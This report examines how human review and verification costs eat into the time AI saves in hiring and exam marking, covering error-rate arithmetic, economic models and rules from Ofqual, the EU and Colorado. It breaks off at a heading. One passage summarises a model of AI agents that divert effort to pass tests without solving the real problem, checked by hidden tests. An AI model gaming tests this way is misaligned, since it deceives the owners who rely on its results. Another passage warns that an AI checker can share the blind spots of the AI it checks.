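# Monitoring, human review and the productivity of AI in hiring and educational assessment

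## How AI is used in hiring and assessment, and what has to be checked

Institutional use of artificial intelligence (AI) is use by employers, schools and exam bodies. Employers use it to sort job applications, run first interviews and score the answers. Schools and exam bodies use it, so far more cautiously, to mark work and to check marks given by people. Candidate use is use by job applicants and students. They mostly use large language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text in reply to written instructions) to write covering letters, essays and code, and sometimes to answer questions during a live interview or test.

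AI saves time for assessors and for the people they assess, but either use can lead to a wrong result. A firm may turn away a good applicant because a program misread a CV, or hire a weak one because a chatbot supplied the answers. Staff therefore have to check, which takes up the time that AI was supposed to free.

### One job application

The *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) from Hirevue, which sells interview software, describes hiring teams using AI to write job descriptions, screen applicants, schedule interviews and support the decision. Applicants use it to explore roles, polish their CVs and covering letters, and prepare for interviews. AI also makes applying quick. The average UK graduate vacancy now draws 140 applications, nearly twice as many as a couple of years ago, according to Prospects Luminate, a careers research site.

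Once the application arrives, software sorts the CV into fields such as employers, dates and skills, compares them with the job's requirements, and ranks the applicant or drops them. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, treat these as separate steps because each fails in its own way. A single final score does not show which step went wrong. The first step may misread the CV. A search may never retrieve a suitable person. A ranking model trained on recruiters' past clicks may fail to distinguish the people who were qualified from those the platform happened to display.

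One in 20 job applications reaches an interview, and AI filters reject the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026). Greenhouse, a hiring software company, says three in 100 lead to any conversation, as reported in Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The remaining applicants may then be interviewed by an AI, and some of them will have an AI assistant telling them what to say. A recruiter sees the scores, people interview a shortlist, and a manager makes an offer.

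A person usually makes the last decision, but only about the few applicants left after filtering. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works and found none establishing that a system can safely make final employment decisions alone. If a filter removes 95 of every 100 applications and nobody reviews them, its result is the final decision for those 95.

### One exam script

Pupils in England usually sit GCSE exams at 16. They write by hand in a supervised hall, so they have little opportunity to use AI. They have much more opportunity to use it in coursework, which they may draft at home.

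After an exam, the exam body scans each script, and an examiner trained on the mark scheme usually marks it on screen. The exam body may monitor the marks statistically as they come in. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes where AI could be used in this process. Software would first have to read the handwriting. It could then generate a mark using fixed rules, a model trained on answers that people have marked, or a general language model with the mark scheme in its instructions. It could also assist an examiner by marking the same answers in parallel, so that a script goes to a second person if the two marks differ widely, or by picking out unusual answers.

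Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker. Automated essay scoring is well established elsewhere, including in the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English. It is harder to use for exams in England because, as Williamson points out, exam bodies write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand. They therefore rarely have a stock of marked answers on which to train a model, or to test one before the real scripts arrive.

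### Two things to check

Verification means checking whether the AI's judgement is right when institutions use AI, and whether the work is the candidate's own when candidates use it. Answering one question does not help answer the other, because software can mark an essay fairly or unfairly whether or not a chatbot wrote it.

Checking a judgement and checking authorship also call for different evidence. Checking a judgement requires something to compare it with. A multiple-choice answer has a correct mark, but a long essay may have a range of legitimate marks. Exam bodies can use the senior examiner's mark as the reference, though Williamson notes that this measures agreement more than accuracy. The standard in hiring is weaker still. A model may predict a company's past decisions better than its predecessor, but Zhao and Wei caution that this does not prove that the company now hires better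 people. Checking authorship requires evidence of how the work was produced, and the finished text may contain very little of it.

A candidate's use of AI is misuse only when it breaks the rules of the task, and those rules differ between classrooms. In the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026), a survey of teachers in England, 19% of secondary teachers said pupils may use generative AI in at least some of the work they are set, while 71% said pupils may not. Staff can also misuse AI. Under government guidance in England, teachers can use AI for "low-stakes" marking but should always check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. A teacher who let a chatbot decide a coursework grade without checking it would be going against that guidance.

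When verification finds an error, somebody must be able to act on it. Human oversight means that a person can understand, correct or overrule an AI system's output, and European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong. These people must understand when to intervene and have the power to do so. A recruiter who must sign off 300 scores in a morning, without seeing the interviews behind them, lacks both that understanding and that power. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

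### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one whose errors seriously harm a person or an institution and are hard to reverse. Awarding a GCSE grade qualifies, but marking a practice quiz does not, because a wrong mark only annoys the pupil briefly and the teacher can fix it the next day. Williamson describes qualifications as a kind of currency, which people exchange for jobs and university places and which loses value if the public stops trusting it. Mistakes mainly harm the candidate, while the institution gets the savings from AI, which is one reason the institution's budget alone should not determine how much checking is done.

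The kind of error matters as well as its size. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who observed that parents and students forgive random errors in marking more readily than bias. A tired examiner affects one pile of scripts, but a model that undervalues a certain way of phrasing an answer can do so in every script in the country.

A wrong decision is easier to reverse in exams than in hiring, because the script still exists and somebody can mark it again. In hiring, the employer may well have given the job to someone else by the time anyone finds the mistake. Even for exams, Williamson asks whether a person must re-mark every response if a check finds a wrong AI mark that nobody can explain.

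Candidates also need a way to contest the result. UK policy on AI lists "contestability and redress" among its five principles, and exam candidates can ask for an enquiry after results. An appeal works best when the candidate has an explanation of the result, but this is hard to get from a large language model because even its designers cannot easily trace why a given answer produced a given mark. An applicant who gets a form rejection has less basis for an appeal than a student with a marked script.

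All this is hard to measure, mainly because many errors never come to light. A second examiner is unlikely to see a script unless the exam body samples it for quality control or investigates it after an enquiry. The problem is worse in hiring, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. In Greenhouse's poll, 90% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because of suspected fake or AI-generated applications, but that figure only measures worry. To learn how often it happens, an employer would have to thoroughly investigate a sample of rejected applications, preferably chosen at random.

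### Counting the errors

Suppose a school runs 100 essays, 10 of them AI-written, through a tool that flags AI-written text. These invented numbers show how the basic measures are related.

| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Student's own work | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that actually involve misuse, here 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of misuse cases that the tool misses, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest work that the tool wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

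With a false-positive rate of 10%, nine of the 17 students in the "flags it" column did nothing wrong. The tool classifies 89 of the 100 essays correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would get 90 right.

The share of flags that are false depends on the base rate, meaning the proportion of essays that are AI-written. If half the essays are AI-written, the same tool flags 40 of them along with 5 honest ones, so only one flag in nine is false. If 2% are AI-written, about six in seven flags are false. To judge how far to trust a flag, a school therefore needs some idea of how common misuse is, as well as the detector's error rates, which vary a good deal between tools and kinds of text.

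The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI's marks, where the base rate is the share of marks that are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a reviewer who checks every script reads 50 for each error and may still miss it.

Most surveys of misuse do not measure how common it is. The Institute of Student Employers, whose members recruit graduates in the UK, found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment, including unauthorised AI use, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). A YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers for the education technology show Bett found that 76% of secondary teachers thought they had graded AI-generated work in the past year, according to Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*.

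These are counts of employers and teachers who think they have met at least one case. If a teacher grades 300 pieces of work a year, recognises AI writing every time, and works in a school where one piece in 200 is AI-written, the chance of meeting at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A base rate of half a percent could therefore produce a figure like YouGov's, but so could a rate many times higher if teachers fail to recognise most of the AI writing they see. Asking candidates gets somewhat closer to the actual rate. According to Prospects Luminate, one in ten students told a 2025 survey that they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. That figure still counts students rather than tests, and it depends on students answering honestly.

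### How common AI is in hiring and marking

Estimates of AI use in hiring differ widely. SHRM, the US professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported using AI in recruiting. Three months later, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from the CV-writing service MyPerfectResume, put the share of employers using AI in hiring decisions at 73%. Different samples may explain some of the gap, since MyPerfectResume's 1,000 respondents all took part in hiring and workforce decisions, whereas SHRM surveyed HR staff in general.

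SHRM's figure is the better guide to the typical US employer, but it probably understates how often the typical applicant encounters AI, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use it. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Employers are also increasingly using AI closer to the hiring decision itself. In Greenhouse's November 2026 report, covering 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews. Greenhouse has a product to sell, so that figure may be too high.

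AI is much less common in marking. Eight in ten teachers in the YouGov poll used AI for their work, but only 8% of those users, or roughly 6% of all teachers polled, marked or graded with it. The Department for Education survey found a much higher figure of 34% among secondary teachers who had used generative AI, but its category also included assessments, plagiarism checks and feedback. Both surveys cover teachers' own work in schools, not the marking of public exams.

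Employers are already adding checks. Greenhouse found that 57% of recruiters had added another human interview in response to the surge of AI-assisted applications. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment*, from the Institute of Student Employers, found that 33% of employers said generative AI was leading them to redesign their selection process, up from 23% a year before. Many employers cannot say whether they still benefit overall, since 56% of SHRM's respondents did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. How much of the time that AI saves is left after the checks, and which checks preserve most of it?

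## When the cost of checking cancels the time saved

The time left after checking depends on a few quantities that an employer or exam body can measure. Suppose a person needs h minutes to handle a case unaided, such as marking a script or reading an application, and a minutes to run the AI on it instead. Staff then check a fraction q of the cases, the review share, and spend r minutes on each check. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer catches a share f of the errors in the cases they check. The net saving per case, in minutes of staff time, is

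S = h − a − q(r + e·f·h)

The e·f·h term covers corrections, because a reviewer who catches an error must redo the case by hand. After review, the share of cases still wrong is e(1 − q·f).

In an invented example, an examiner takes 20 minutes to mark a long script by hand, 1 minute to put it through the AI and 12 minutes to review the AI's mark. Review therefore cuts the time saved from 19 minutes to 7. The AI gets 10% of marks wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, though real reviewers catch fewer when they are tired or rushed.

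| Scripts reviewed | Minutes saved per script | Marks still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 10% |
| One in five | 16.4 | 8.8% |
| All | 5.8 | 4% |

Reviewing everything uses up about 70% of the time the AI saved. For 1,000 scripts, reviewing all of them instead of one in five takes another 176 hours and corrects 48 more wrong marks, or 3 hours 40 minutes each. Few teachers would spend that long correcting a mark on a practice quiz, but it might be reasonable for a grade that decides a university place.

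Full review stops saving time once r exceeds 17.8 minutes, and a careful check can easily take that long. An examiner who marks the script afresh before looking at the AI's mark needs the full 20 minutes, so the exam body spends 2.2 minutes more per script than it would without AI. Short tasks leave even less time for checking. If a recruiter can either read a CV in two minutes or run the AI in six seconds and check its summary in a minute and a half, full review saves 17 seconds per CV, assuming the same error and catch rates.

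The formula leaves out some drawbacks of review. Reviewers sometimes overrule a correct output. If they do so for 5% of the AI's correct marks, the extra marking cuts the time saved under full review from 5.8 minutes to 4.9, and some of the new marks will be wrong. A 12-minute review can also delay a decision for days if the case waits in a queue. But people working unaided also make mistakes, so a 4% error rate after review may still be an improvement.

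### How a worker decides whether to check

In the formula, r and f are separate numbers, but the time a reviewer spends partly determines what they catch. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build this link into a mathematical model of a single worker. The worker can either do a task themselves, or give it to an AI and choose how hard to check the result.

The worker hands over the task with probability d and checks with effort s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Working by hand, the worker is right with probability p_w. The AI is right with probability p_a. If the AI is wrong, checking reveals the error with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task, again with probability p_w of getting it right. The chance of success is therefore

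p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·[p_a + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w]

Doing the task by hand costs the worker C_w in effort. Handing it over costs, on average,

C_a + C_v(s) + φ(s)·(1 − p_a)·C_w

where C_a is the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. This sum has the same form as a + r + e·f·h, the staff time per case under full review.

Huang and colleagues assume that each extra bit of effort uncovers fewer errors than the last (φ is concave) and costs more (C_v is convex). A quick look is enough to spot marks that do not add up to the total, but subtler mistakes may take a full recalculation or a call to a specialist.

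In the main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker hands over the task and catches a share φ of the AI's errors, the result is correct with probability 0.65 + 0.2625·φ. This exceeds 0.75 only if φ is above 0.10/0.2625, or about 38%, so a worker who catches a smaller share would be more accurate working alone. A worker who caught every error would be right 91% of the time.

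The worker cares about more than accuracy, however. In the example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and effort also reduces the payoff. The payoff changes linearly with d, so if handing over is even slightly better than working by hand, handing over every time is best. Small differences between workers can therefore produce abrupt switches in behaviour.

For workers who are so poor at checking that it isn't worth the effort, handing a task to the AI lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. With 14 units at stake, that is an expected loss of 1.4 units. A worker who needs 1.35 units of effort to do the task therefore does it by hand and is right 75% of the time, while one who needs 1.45 units hands it over unchecked and is right 65% of the time.

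A small improvement in checking skill can also lead a worker to start using AI and become slightly less accurate. Huang and colleagues rate this skill on a scale from 0 to 1. For a worker who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, a skill of 0.35 is just too low to make AI worthwhile. At 0.36, the worker gives every task to the AI and checks its work with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. This catches 35% of the AI's errors, but keeping accuracy at 75% would require catching 38%, so accuracy falls to 74.3%.

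In this example, workers move more gradually from unchecked to checked delegation, because they check very little when checking first becomes worthwhile. This move becomes abrupt too if a cursory check finds almost nothing, since workers then either check properly or not at all. Huang and colleagues also try a version in which relying on AI gets more awkward the more a worker does it. Some workers then hand over only part of their work, and the switches become smoother. In a large team, people would also switch at different points, so a manager might see only a slow drift towards less checking.

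### Why the employer gets less checking than it wants

The employer has more to lose from a mistake than the worker does. In the example, the difference between success and failure is 26 units for the employer and 14 for the worker. The employer also feels only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

One example is a worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task by hand and has a checking skill of 0.15. The first bit of checking brings them about 0.9 units of expected benefit per unit of effort, so the sensible choice is not to check. The employer would get about 2 units of benefit from the same effort and give up 0.3. Handing over the task unchecked leaves the worker 0.6 units better off and the employer 2 units worse off.

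This worker isn't lazy and knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more work to it. A tight time limit can have a similar effect by leaving too little time to do the work manually or check the AI's output thoroughly.

A better AI can also make results worse. Suppose its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, which reduces a worker's expected loss from handing over a task unchecked from 1.4 units to 0.7. A weak checker who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand used to do it that way, with 75% accuracy. That worker now gives the task to the AI, and accuracy falls to 70%.

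Huang and colleagues consider several remedies. An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly. In their example, a small reward leads more workers to check, but the effect on any one worker may be small. With a reward of 0.2 units per unit of effort, the worker with a skill of 0.15 starts checking, but only enough to catch about 5% of the AI's errors. If a point of improvement costs the same in either kind of training, bringing workers up to the employer's standard usually costs less by training them to check than by training them to work faster.

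The model is theoretical, and Huang and colleagues apply it to real data as an illustration rather than a test. They took one clinician from a study of chest X-rays and counted a case as correct only if all 14 diagnoses matched the experts'. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right working alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. By the model's measure, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to do as well as when working alone, but one more correct case would have doubled the 9%. The clinician also took longer with the AI than without it, and Huang and colleagues find a time saving only after subtracting an allowance for using the software.

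How well the model fits hiring and assessment depends on who decides to use the AI. It fits a teacher who can choose whether to mark coursework with a chatbot. A recruiter whose employer has already bought a screening system may have no say over d and can choose only s. In that case the recruiter can't switch abruptly back to manual work, but still has the same reason to check too little.

### Producing gets cheaper faster than checking

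Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.) They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result.

In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. As computers get faster and data accumulate, it falls towards zero. The cost of verifying is

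c_H = w·t / S_nm

where w is the wage of the person checking, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S_nm is that person's experience. None of these improves automatically with computing power. Experience helps an expert to judge a result sooner, but experts also charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking gets dearer.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to verify the work when checking it costs less than the firm's verification budget, B. These two conditions give four zones. The zone names below come from Catalini and colleagues, and this report's examples apply them to hiring and assessment.

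| Zone | Is AI cheap enough? | Is checking affordable? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Marking multiple-choice answers |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Ranking 5,000 CVs by likely job performance |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Running a practical exam in a school laboratory |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a head teacher |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom half of the table to the top. Unless checking gets cheaper too, many of them fall into the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to use AI but cannot afford to check whether it works.

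The delay t is a particular problem in hiring. A senior examiner can re-mark a script the same day, but an employer may need a year to learn whether a new recruit performs well. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as part of the cost of verification even when the checking itself takes little time, because someone remains responsible for the outcome during it.

They also expect experience to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to learn from. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced examiners could become scarcer too if new ones only ever approve an AI's marks. In the net-saving formula, f would gradually fall, and nobody would notice from the time sheets.

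Catalini and colleagues largely assume the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it. Their formula for automating includes computing power but their main formula for verifying does not, so the gap almost inevitably widens in their model. They do not estimate either cost for any real job.

Still, the marking example supports part of their case. If the AI took no staff time to run, full review would save 6.8 minutes per script instead of 5.8. If the AI instead made mistakes in 2% of scripts rather than 10%, the saving would also be 6.8 minutes. When staff review every script, the 12 minutes of reading take up most of their time, so even a much better AI would add little to the saving.

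A better AI helps if staff respond by reviewing less. With 2% of marks wrong at the start, reviewing one script in five saves 16.6 minutes and leaves 1.8% wrong. That is nearly three times the time saved by fully reviewing the weaker AI's marks, with fewer than half the errors. The exam body has to know that the error rate is 2%, but it can estimate that from a sample. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will have to sample, and they treat it as a sign that oversight is falling behind. For marking, sampling could work well if errors are rare and the sample is large enough to show that they are.

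### Costly state verification

Economists studied the cost of verifying claims long before AI. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, analysed people whose wealth varies by chance and who want to insure one another. Only the owner knows how much he has, unless somebody pays to verify it. Each person can therefore falsely claim to be poor, and checking every claim would reduce the benefit of the insurance.

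One answer is to write contracts that rarely require a check. According to the lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, Townsend's model shows that debt is an optimal response when verification is costly. A lender who is owed a share of a firm's profits has to inspect the accounts every year, but one who is owed a fixed sum needs to pay for an inspection only when the firm says it cannot pay.

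Candidates' use of AI raises much the same problem. A student knows whether a chatbot wrote the essay, but the school can find out only with some effort, if at all. A teacher who stops counting homework towards the final grade is using something like the lender's solution, because the grade no longer depends on a fact that only the student knows.

The comparison is looser for institutional use. In Townsend's model, costly verification always reveals the truth, whereas a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on a script may still miss an error. The model also assumes that the party being checked knows the truth and may hide it, which does not apply to a marking program. Huang and colleagues add that the institution decides when to verify in Townsend's line of work, while the worker decides in their own model. An exam body can order its examiners to review every script and still have little control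 over how closely they read.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Checking is often quick and requires little skill, unlike the checking discussed so far. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks, which are quick and do not require redoing the work, from unbounded ones. For example, a student who cannot solve an equation can still check an answer by substituting it back in and seeing whether the two sides match. Similarly, a student can reject a probability of 1.3 without examining the method used to calculate it.

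An unbounded check takes roughly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more. Osano's examples include deciding whether a population follows an exponential or a logistic curve (one that levels off), and whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Substitution can't settle these questions. Osano concludes that students' ability to verify an AI's output on their own should limit how much they delegate to it.

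The distinction carries over to hiring and assessment, where a single case usually contains both kinds of work:

| Output | Cheap check | What still needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taken from a CV | Compare dates and employers with the original | Whether the experience suits the job |
| Summary of an interview | Find each quotation in the transcript | Whether the summary is fair |
| Marks for a short answer | Add up the marks and look for the required terms | Whether an unusual answer deserves credit |
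| A candidate's code | Run it against tests | Whether the design is sound and the candidate understands it |

A quicker check can take less staff time per error removed, even if it catches fewer errors. Suppose an AI marker has to show which lines of a script earned each mark, and an examiner can check these in 3 minutes. This check catches only 20% of the wrong marks, against 60% for the 12-minute review. Applied to every script, it saves an average of 15.6 minutes per script and leaves 8% of marks wrong. Giving one script in five the 12-minute review saves an average of 16.4 minutes per script but leaves 8.8% wrong. Including the time spent on corrections, the quick check takes 170 minutes of staff time per error removed, and the full review takes 220.

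But the quick check cannot catch every kind of error. If the AI quotes the right lines but misjudges their quality, an examiner who only confirms the quotations will approve the wrong mark every time. An exam body that wants fewer than 8% of marks wrong has to either pay for some expert reading too or get a better AI.

Producing work in a different form sometimes makes it much faster to check. For example, if a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, and a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one intended. Essays and interviews have no equivalent, because examiners and recruiters do not agree closely enough on what a correct judgement is.

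Reviewers also have to learn the skills that demanding checks require. Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better in practice than those who never had it, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The experiment was short and did not study examiners, but it lends some support to Catalini and colleagues' worry about beginners and suggests that how people use AI matters.

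### Using AI to check AI

When human time is the bottleneck, another AI can do the checking, but it may share the first system's blind spots, and an error that both make looks like agreement. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checking in an extension of their model. The cost of verifying then falls with computing power, just as the cost of automating does, but they call this result an illusion. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, MIT Sloan's account of the paper, that Catalini sees it as a false sense of confidence.

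The marking example shows how that could happen. A second AI marks every script, and an examiner spends 12 minutes on each one where the two disagree. If the second AI disagrees with 10% of the first one's correct marks and 60% of its wrong ones, the examiner reviews 15% of scripts. The exam body then saves 16.5 minutes per script, and 6.4% of marks stay wrong. Checking a random fifth of scripts saves about the same time but leaves 8.8% wrong.

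Now suppose that the two AIs share most of their mistakes, so that the second disagrees with only 20% of the wrong marks. The examiner sees 11% of scripts, the saving rises to 17.4 minutes, and 8.8% of marks are now wrong. A manager who saw only the first two figures would think the system had improved, since the two AIs agree more often and staff spend less time on review.

Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a large problem but do not measure them. An exam body could do so by having senior examiners re-mark a random sample of the scripts on which both AIs agreed. If few of those marks are wrong, the second AI is a useful check. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning against relying on an AI checker without such a sample than as a case against AI checkers in general. Checking the sample still takes expert time, so AI can reduce the human work of verification but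 not eliminate it.

### Do employers buy too little checking?

Catalini and colleagues think that firms, left to themselves, will verify too little. A firm that checks its AI pays the whole cost, but part of the benefit goes to others the errors would have harmed. A firm therefore spends less on checking when it bears a smaller share of the harm.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that this does not always follow. He models firms whose AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) divert some of their computing capacity to a task the owners do not want, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make this diversion less rewarding.

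A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its AI, but when all firms do so, production expands, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work by the AI then becomes less profitable. This weakens the AI's incentive to do it, so each firm gains less than it expected. If the AI's diversion from useful work carries no wider danger, Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. If diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone, more verification may or may not be worth it. In that case, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps, even where adding verification on top of existing spending would not.

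Pinter's result shows that firms don't always check too little. It is less relevant to a school or a recruitment team, because it concerns AI agents that pursue a score of their own rather than programs that make mistakes, such as marking software, and because the effect depends on wages across a whole economy. In hiring, a wrong rejection mainly harms the applicant. An employer that counts only its own costs has little reason to spend 12 minutes preventing that harm, so Catalini and colleagues' prediction seems the better guide. The employer will consider the applicant's loss when budgeting for checks only if a law, a regulator or its own rules require it.

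## Rules on who may use AI, and for what

In the net-saving formula, an employer or exam body chooses the review share q. Rules on institutional use limit that choice. A regulator may require a person to handle every case, a law may let rejected applicants request a review, or a city may require an audit of the software but no review of individual decisions. These rules take very different amounts of staff time. Rules on candidate use also take staff time, because someone has to find out who broke them.

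### A person has to set the mark

Ofqual told exam bodies in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its regulations, according to the education magazine Tes in *Exams*. Ofqual's reasons were that the regulations call for human judgement and that AI marking could be biased, inaccurate and opaque. Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews the marking, as the exam body Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, and the ban follows from this definition. Gateway also applies the ban to work that colleges mark themselves.

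Ofqual's AI policy does not count a program as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it cannot adapt beyond them, so the ban does not stop software from marking a multiple-choice paper against a key. The ban matters most for essays and other long answers, which take examiners the most time.

How much time an exam body can save under this rule depends on what "sole" means. Williamson describes the forbidden use in one place as AI being the only mechanism that determines a student's mark, and in another as AI being the "sole or primary marker". Under the first wording, an examiner may only need to review and approve each AI mark. In the earlier marking example, that would save 5.8 minutes per script, compared with 19 without review. Under the second wording, the examiner has to mark the script first and the AI can only check the result, so the exam body saves time only if the AI replaces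 a second examiner. Reviewing one script in five would save an average of 16.4 minutes per script, but the AI alone would set the marks on the other four, which seems to break the rule under either wording.

Williamson does not say how much human involvement is enough, and acknowledges that adding human review without losing the efficiency gain is hard. Until Ofqual decides how much is enough, an exam body cannot know in advance what an AI marker would save. Using AI for quality assurance is a safer investment, because examiners still set the marks and Ofqual supports work on it.

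Colleges face a looser version of the same rule. *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the vocational exam body City & Guilds, lets assessors use AI to help with marking but holds them fully accountable for the marks they give. However, a signed mark sheet does not show whether the assessor read the work.

### Europe's duties start in December 2027

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who provide and use them, but does not require a person to make the decision. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams. The list also covers software that assesses learning outcomes or monitors tests for cheating. A school can therefore face the same duties for a tool that monitors students during tests as for one that marks their work.

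The company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. The employer or school that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set the share of hiring or marking decisions that a person must review. An employer could put one trained person in charge of a filter that handles 5,000 applications and argue that this is oversight. Nobody has tested that argument, because these duties do not apply yet.

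The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and postponed them. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. In the meantime, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made entirely by software.

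### Human review on request in Colorado

Colorado's law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it as Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Employers must tell applicants that they use an automated system in the decision. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", but the employer has to provide it only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

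The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines this review closely. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the primary evidence, such as the application itself, and not default to the system's output, so a recruiter who approves scores without opening the CVs does not meet the standard. They also need enough information to understand what the output is for, what its limits are and which main factors produced it.

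Since review happens only on request, the total time it takes depends on how many people ask. Draft rules from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) give the example of an employer whose AI selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview, which leaves 77 people to notify. At the speeds in the earlier CV example, the AI saves 165 minutes on the 87 applications before any review. If a documented review takes 15 minutes, requests from 11 people, or one in seven of those rejected, use up that saving. The law firm Seyfarth expects the draft rules to make review a staffed, documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible, so 15 minutes may be too low.

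If only two people ask for a review, the employer keeps most of the saving, but any mistakes about the other 75 go uncorrected. The people who ask are not necessarily the ones the AI misjudged, because rejected applicants rarely know how they compared with the ten on the shortlist. Nobody asks for a review after the AI has wrongly shortlisted them.

Business groups also dispute when the law should apply. It covers a system only if the output "materially influences" a decision. Under an interim draft of the rules from October, the state would presume such influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently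 reached the same conclusion would also trigger the presumption, so employers would have less reason to pay for such a reviewer.

Crenshaw is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence, since a good AI and a good recruiter will agree most of the time. Crenshaw's point about incentives is weaker, because the draft lets employers rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A firm could create that evidence by having recruiters record their own views before they see the score.

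Early enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 the office must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. According to Crenshaw, the office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended altogether after the AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April. However, the Colorado Attorney General's official notice, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. So does Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, written six weeks after Mills's article.

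### Exemptions for employers that review

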